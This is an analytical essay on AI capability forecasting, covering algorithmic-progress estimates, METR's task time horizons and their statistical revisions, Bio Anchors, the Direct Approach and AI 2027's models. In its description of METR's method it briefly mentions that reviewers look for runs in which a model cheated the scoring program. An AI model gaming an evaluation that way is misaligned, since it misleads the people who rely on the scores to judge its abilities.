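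Ho doubts that new algorithms alone explain such fast progress. A tenfold gain each year would compound to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks that better training data and scale-dependent innovations both played a large part. He considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible. He also notes that underestimating algorithmic progress may have made the median date in Bio Anchors, an influential timeline model, more than a decade too late.

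Other recent estimates differ even more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress at 1.6 times a year for fixed data and model size. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times a year by tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach a given level of ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
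|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, mostly model design | 2.1 times | 41 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, including better data | 2.7 times | 140 times |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing abilities, including post-training | 16–60 times | 1 million to 780 million times |

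Part of this range reflects different definitions. For example, a developer can catch up using little compute by training a small model on a larger model's output, but building the first model with a new ability takes more. Estimates also depend on the method. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) tracked the compute needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy, and found that it halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60% but every 0.7 months for 88%.

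The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain than that of training compute. Over five years, Epoch AI's interval for growth in training compute runs from about 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold, so the upper end is less than eight times the lower end. Ho's interval for algorithmic progress over the same period runs from 32-fold to more than 300-million-fold.

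## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

In March 2025, METR published a trend in what AI models can do, rather than in the compute and efficiency that go into them. It found that the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasts such as AI 2027 soon extrapolated this trend. METR has since revised its estimates for individual models, in one case by more than half, and the recent part of the trend has become steeper.

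### From timed tasks to a trend line

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

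METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies mainly on an expert's estimate.

Each AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, with tools for running code and editing files. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program.

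For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the success rate is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A fitting program picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so 16 versions of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

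The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With β = 0.6, it is only a tenth.

Finally, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots their horizons on a logarithmic axis against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to calculate the individual horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

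A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work by itself. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate rarely means that a model has an even chance of completing each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

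If attempts were independent, a curve like METR's would predict that all of a model's attempts at a task agree about 60% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October 2026 reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, found that all attempts agreed 83% of the time. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information. To narrow the uncertainty, METR needs more tasks, and long ones are expensive to make.

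### How new tasks changed the horizons

METR released version 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring programs had errors, or models could cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR's announcement compares the two versions for the models it tested again:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
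|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's under version 1.0 and 91 times as long under version 1.1, although the models themselves had not changed. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but this had much less effect than the new tasks.

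Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the task lengths that matter most for recent models are mostly experts' guesses.

METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so every update to them can change what they measure.

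### The regularization mistake

In March 2026, METR found that its program had not been fitting the curve it described, because it was maximising the probability of the data minus a penalty proportional to β². Statisticians often use such a penalty, called *regularization*, to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but here it pulled β towards zero and made every curve too flat.

A flatter curve can lengthen or shorten the estimated horizon, depending on where a model's results are. Suppose the data firmly establish that a strong model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. Any reasonable curve has to pass near that point. With β = 0.6, the curve then falls to 50% at 10 hours, and flattening it to β = 0.5 moves the 50% point to 16 hours. For a weak model that succeeds only 20% of the time on one-hour tasks, the same flattening moves the 50% point from 6 minutes to less than 4.

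The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated progress. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. After the correction these were 11 hours 59 minutes and about 1 hour 10 minutes. The figures imply that β rose from 0.53 to 0.59, and the two curves look like this:

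| Task length | Predicted success with the penalty | Predicted success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 52% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 41% | 37% |

The curves' horizons are two and a half hours apart, even though the curves differ by at most about four percentage points over the whole range of tasks. No one could choose between them by looking at a plot of the results.

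### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

Opus 4.6 was so close to the top of METR's range that METR had few tasks that could show where it started to fail. The central estimate of how long a task it could complete was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

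That interval covers how much the result would vary with a different sample of tasks, but not with other choices of method. METR's Alexander Barry tested many of these choices in a research note in March 2026, using Opus 4.6 as his main example because it was the most sensitive to them.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| Penalty removed | 11 hours 59 minutes |
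| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours |
| Same β for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the third row, giving the model a better record on easy tasks shortens its horizon, which seems paradoxical. The reason is that models occasionally fail trivial tasks, where a steep curve predicts near-certain success. The fitting program penalizes a failure at a predicted 99.9% chance of success ten times as heavily as one at a predicted 50%, so these failures produce a flatter curve and move the 50% point toward longer tasks. A few mistakes on one-minute tasks can therefore add hours to a strong model's horizon.

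Barry tried curves that allow for such failures and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He also left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on the omitted family. The method that predicted best gave every model the same slope, β. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds enough noise to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

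About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models, but shortens Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks, several of which Opus 4.6 solved far more often than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, its horizon is almost five hours longer because a few tasks happened to suit it.

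*Errors in task lengths.* People work at very different speeds. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' guesses within a factor of four. Some tasks are in the longest group because somebody overestimated them, so a model that solves them gets too much credit.

Barry used two methods to estimate the effect. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. He also added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error to get the adjusted figures in the table. This second method is rough. Adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes barely changed Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry can't rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

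Most of these alternatives lower the estimate, while the published interval extends much further upwards than downwards. The common-slope method predicts unseen results best, and adjusting for errors in task lengths changes its estimate by only 6%. About eight hours is therefore, on this evidence, a better central guess for Opus 4.6 than twelve. Barry concludes that reasonable choices mostly give estimates inside the wide interval, and that the selection of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty.

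METR's tasks were too easy to reliably measure models that came after Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### How fast the horizons are growing

The doubling time depends on which models are in the trend and which tasks METR used to test them. These figures, in days, all come from its announcement of version 1.1:

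| Models released since | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

The first row barely changes between versions, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old time horizons in both trends. The new tasks shortened the doubling time in the second row by a fifth.

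For models since 2023, the new doubling time of 131 days falls just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, but METR kept most of the old ones. A change this large from a partial update suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the old interval implies.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR added tasks with much longer estimated human times and that some abilities kept improving exponentially. The fast growth therefore continued after models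 outgrew the older tasks. But longer tasks are harder to time, so the estimates of their lengths matter more.

### Whether the speed-up is a real break

Anyone who looks for a fast stretch in a noisy trend will probably find one, and a later starting date leaves fewer AI models to fit the trend to. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after the release of version 1.1, notes that METR's original report already mentioned possible doubling every three to five months since 2024, but had only six data points for it.

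Such short trends are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A few months later, METR's version 1.0 figure for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days, shorter than the August estimate for either year. Part of the difference may come from the method of calculation, but METR had also added two new record-holders, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5, and a couple of strong models at the end of a short trend can change its slope considerably.

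A better test is to see whether other measurements sped up at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: METR's horizons, Epoch AI's own general capability index, a combined score from several maths tests, and a machine-learning coding test called WeirdML V2. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well they predicted the following six months, repeating this as more data became available. A curve that merely follows the noise in past results should predict later ones badly.

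Three of the four measurements showed strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Two lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and another for *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI counted only major releases, and when it corrected for developers now releasing models more often.

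WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too short a period to detect a change.

Epoch AI's general index and its maths score also accelerated. Neither uses METR's figures for how long tasks take people, so errors in those figures cannot explain the acceleration in Epoch's measures. The speed-up is therefore unlikely to come only from METR's choice of tasks or starting date. But all three measurements mainly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning.

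One critic, replying to readers at the news site Transformer, makes a similar objection to METR's comparison of trends in different fields. He argues that the agreement between these trends is weak evidence for METR's trend, because many of the other fields' task lengths are also guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and the leading companies train hard for all of them.

The evidence does not show whether progress sped up once to a new steady rate or is still accelerating. In Epoch AI's test, several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well as the pair of straight lines. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth patterns to the version 1.1 data and found that they matched it equally well but gave very different forecasts. A forecaster can extend the recent line if the new rate is steady, but that line will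 soon be too low if progress is still accelerating.

It could also be too high. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending. While that share is small, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than its total compute, but not for long. No such slowdown was visible at Anthropic by late 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's scores on its own capability index had been rising almost twice as fast as before. The reasons remain uncertain.

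### A tenfold rise does not always mean the same thing

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley study relaxed this assumption by replacing the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a *spline*, a flexible curve that follows the data and here can never slope downwards. All 26 models in the study share one spline, but each has its own ability. In the study's fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which the fitting program infers from which models solve it.

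The resulting curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A typical 30-minute task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical 2-minute task. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

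The study tested its methods on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions of the spline did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the period of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some of these models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curves.

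The models whose estimates changed most are also the starting points for the trend since 2023, and they include those whose time horizons METR cut by 35% and 57% in version 1.1. Any claim about how much faster horizons have grown since GPT-4 therefore depends on a starting value that two careful revisions have changed substantially.

The study does not dispute the exponential trend. It plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, and rescaled them to fit METR's graph. The resulting points almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and were visibly closer to them than the study's own improved horizons were. METR's graph therefore seems to be a good record of general ability on these tasks, but a less reliable guide to how long a task a model can complete.

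That distinction becomes important beyond 30 hours, where METR's version 1.1 has no tasks. The relationship between length and difficulty could be flat there again, or unusually steep. If 300-hour tasks were no harder for AI than 30-hour ones, a small improvement would raise the horizon tenfold. If they were much harder, the horizon could stall while models kept improving at the usual rate. Anyone forecasting when AI will complete month-long projects has to make an assumption about this relationship, because the existing data don't show what it is.

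### Errors in the human times

Another reanalysis looked at the human side of the measurement. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on LessWrong in November, carried the uncertainty in these lengths through to the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable:

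- Including random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These results are consistent with each other. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as the relevant experts, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would double. On a logarithmic graph, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same.

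METR uses only successful attempts, which makes some tasks look shorter than they are. If somebody gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours for a person like that. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons, so he does not think every failure should count. Counting failures raises the estimate, while most of Barry's corrections lower it. Raising an estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes by 28–47% gives about 11 to 12 hours, close to METR's figure. The two analyses use different methods and cannot simply be combined, but they show why the true value is so hard to determine.

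The slope would change if the errors grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the growth in horizons look too slow. He could not test this without more data from METR. Kwa mentions a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham. METR never timed people on most of the long tasks, so a consistent error in the guessed task times could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

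Kwa argues that errors in measuring task length have little effect on the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the longest tasks are half as long as METR estimates, one of those doublings disappears, which lengthens the doubling time by about 8%. The same error would affect the recent trend more, because the horizon grew by only six and a half doublings from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Losing one would lengthen the doubling time by about 18%.

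METR requires a 50% success rate from the AI at every task length, even though people fail at long tasks more often than at short ones. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that this fixed requirement probably understates progress towards human-level performance. In a comment, its author accepts that its alternative estimates are very sensitive to the human data. Comparing AI with a stronger group of people moved the projected date at which AI matches them from early to late 2026.

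### What the tasks leave out

Kwa's note lists several conclusions that people wrongly draw from the graph. A horizon applies to a type of work, and horizons for different types can differ greatly. METR found similar horizons for maths and software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and how often models completed it. Kwa does not know why, given that expensive jobs should generally take people longer.

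Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions, needs no knowledge of a particular company or codebase, and is checked automatically. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might do the same work much faster. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks. In later work, their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

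This limitation is hard to remove because developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that can be checked automatically, and they do so on a large scale. Kwa writes that METR's tasks would overstate real-world ability unless METR made them more realistic than the ones AI companies train on.

In its November 2026 update, METR tried to measure some work that depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results matter for forecasts of AI doing research without human help, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research and there is often no quick way to tell whether the choice was good.

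Some companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's results using Epoch AI's capability index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the comparison converts one index into another and the companies do not measure tasks as METR does. But a gap of this size is unsurprising, since METR itself found 40- to 100-fold differences between types of work.

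METR also cannot estimate horizons at very high reliability, although some work is only worth handing over if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa calculates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than METR has for all lengths together. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, since otherwise even a perfect model would fall short of 99%. The 80% horizon is only a partial substitute, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. In METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes.

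The definition of a time horizon becomes unclear for very long tasks. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues, managers and changing instructions, while all of METR's original tasks are for one person working alone. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need as much feedback from a manager as a person does on a three-year project, or could do the person's job completely independently. He concludes that the question has no right answer, because none of the tasks involves a conversation with a person.

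## How timeline models turn fits into dates

A timeline model estimates when AI will gain a particular ability by extending a trend to a threshold, the value at which the forecaster expects AI to have that ability. Researchers usually have measurements for the trend, but they rely mostly on analogies and guesses for the threshold because nobody has built the AI in question. Three well-known models apply this method to training compute, loss and time horizons.

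### Bio Anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on "biological anchors", now usually called Bio Anchors. It estimates when a developer could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned that many of the inputs were uncertain.

The first half of the model asks how much training compute this would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra used the human brain as a guide, in six different ways. A summary by Epoch AI gives her central estimates and the weight she put on each:

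| Anchor | What the training compute should resemble | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
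| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. "Horizon" here means how much experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it, not the quantity METR measures.

The second half projects when that much compute becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She gave 2050 as her median.

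One half of the model uses a scaling law to estimate how much training data a brain-like network of a given size needs, and the other takes its three growth rates from past trends. The brain comparison, the weights and the horizon lengths are judgment calls.

### The input that was wrong

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Cotra's forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and co-wrote AI 2027, relies on John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with Epoch AI's later estimates. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later estimates put growth at 10.7-fold.

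In a simplified calculation, the choice of growth rate moves the date by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so reaching the medium-horizon anchor requires a 300-billion-fold increase. That takes until about 2041 at 3.6-fold growth a year, and until 2031 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own median was later than 2041, partly because her growth rates slow down over time. Crox did the full calculation on Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors, which adds AI's own contribution to research. With Epoch AI's rates, the extension's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, moved from 2043 to 2030.

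The 30% came mainly from a study of six image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, or progress of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly towards a benchmark but not towards transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of the error, and the rest was already in the study. Image classification at 2012 accuracy was an easy target by then, and progress on easy targets looks slower.

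The 200% figure also comes from a fit, and it is imprecise. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the same quantity runs from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. That range excludes Cotra's 1.3-fold, but the corrected date could still fall several years before or after 2030.

Cotra said she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, she named horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. Horizon length mattered less than she expected. Astral Codex Ten reports that removing every anchor except the most plausible one hardly changes the model's dates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

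Slower growth rates can also move the dates much later. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar ran Cotra's model on predictions made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. With their predictions, the model's median moved from 2050 to about 2090. They also predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, a figure developers passed by 2023. The same model structure has produced medians of 2030, 2050 and about 2090, mostly because people disagreed about how fast its inputs would grow.

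### What critics made of the retrospective

Astral Codex Ten credits two early critics with seeing the weakness. Nostalgebraist noticed that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra gave her growth rates single values instead of ranges. With ranges, a formal sensitivity analysis would probably have shown that the forecast depended heavily on algorithmic progress, and the model would have given more than a 10% probability to dates as early as those now commonly forecast.

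A newer objection concerns the threshold. Cotra assumed that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. In a comment highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that she based this largely on comparing things like dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet the model includes algorithmic progress only from 2020 onward.

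Correcting the growth rate makes this problem worse. At 30% a year, starting the count 20 years earlier or later changes the compute requirement by a factor of 190. At 200% a year, the same shift changes the requirement by a factor of 3.5 billion. If Schneider-Joseph is right, the corrected model's plausible date of 2030 is due in large part to luck, a possibility that Alexander also leaves open.

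In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure had shaped Cotra's conclusion, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. A reply, apparently from Alexander, argued that she had little freedom, because only one study of algorithmic progress suited her purpose and even rounding its figure up would have left the forecast far too late. The reader answered that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022 by making about five other changes, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Whatever this implies about her motives, the reader has a fair point about the model. A careful person could use it to reach dates ten years apart without new data on the trend that mattered most.

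Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened, while others count reasoning models as one.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to set the threshold without reference to the brain. Their Direct Approach uses the Chinchilla formula, in which Besiroglu later helped find the error. They reasoned that if nobody can tell a model's text from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, for example, the model can probably do the intellectual work of writing one.

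The irreducible loss, E, connects this idea to compute. If E measures how unpredictable human text really is, then the loss above E measures how far the model's predictions differ from the truth. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by L − E on average. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes a shift of ln 9, or 2.2, so the judge needs about

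2.2 / (L − E) tokens.

People are worse judges, so the method multiplies this by a *slowdown factor*. The forecaster chooses a length of text, works out how small L − E has to be, and uses the scaling law to find the training compute needed to reach that value. A projection of compute growth then gives the date. Barnett and Besiroglu treated the compute figure as a rough upper limit, since there may be easier ways to build a capable AI than imitating people perfectly.

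The forecast therefore depends on the quantity that the mistake in the Chinchilla fit distorted. The comparison below is a new calculation, not Epoch AI's. It uses the published and corrected constants, with the best split between parameters and tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited model size | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.055 | 0.031 |
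| Total loss above E | 0.101 | 0.063 |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Predicted loss | 1.795 | 1.880 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 22 | 35 |

With the best split, the loss above E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.155) for the published constants. Getting from 0.101 to 0.063 therefore takes

(0.1012/0.0627)^(1/0.155) ≈ 22 times the compute.

With the Chinchilla paper's rounded exponents, it takes 37 times as much training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a forecaster who used the published constants would have put the date about two years too late with either figure.

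The correction has the opposite effect on the predicted total loss. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the published formula gives a lower total loss than the corrected one, lower even than the corrected floor. Someone who used the published formula and defined the threshold as a total loss would therefore have expected AI too early.

Two years is small beside the effect of the slowdown factor, for which there is far less evidence. Suppose the text has to fool people for 10,000 tokens before they are 90% sure. The required training compute, in FLOP, is then:

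| Slowdown factor | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 × 10³⁶ | 1.5 × 10³⁴ |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10³² | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 250 | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

Correcting the constants changes the compute estimate by a factor of 25 to 380, or two to four years of compute growth. Raising the slowdown factor from 10 to 250 changes the estimate by a factor of 70 million, or about eleven years of growth. The exponent is so small that a modest change in the target produces a very large change in the compute required.

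Uncertainty about E, the irreducible loss, is a further weakness. Estimates range from 1.69 to 1.91, a spread more than three times the loss above E at 10²⁶ FLOP. The data constrain how fast loss falls within the tested range, but they provide little evidence about how much of the remaining loss is real unpredictability, and no evidence about how well people judge text or whether fooling them is the right test.

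### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman during 2027. It reached a very large audience, partly because its authors published quantitative models alongside it. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

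The timelines model estimates when there will be a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do a leading AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. The simpler of its two versions extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes in 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months, until it reaches the horizon that each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his colleague chose six weeks.

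Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a *superexponential* curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65, and so on. Even an endless series of such doublings takes only

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

After t months, the horizon is

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

which becomes infinite at t = 45. A computational physicist who published a long critique of the model in mid-2025 objected to this above all. The date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so the starting horizon and the threshold hardly matter. These are the waiting times, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research:

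| Start and threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to six weeks of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| From 15 minutes to ten years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| From 15 nanoseconds to six weeks of work | 206 months | 45 months |

The last row follows an experiment by a Reddit user, who set the starting time horizon in the original simulation to 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely date in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the superexponential curve, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the date by 15 months. The date therefore depends little on METR's measurement of current AI and heavily on the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, which the original model treated as exactly known. If the reduction were 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months.

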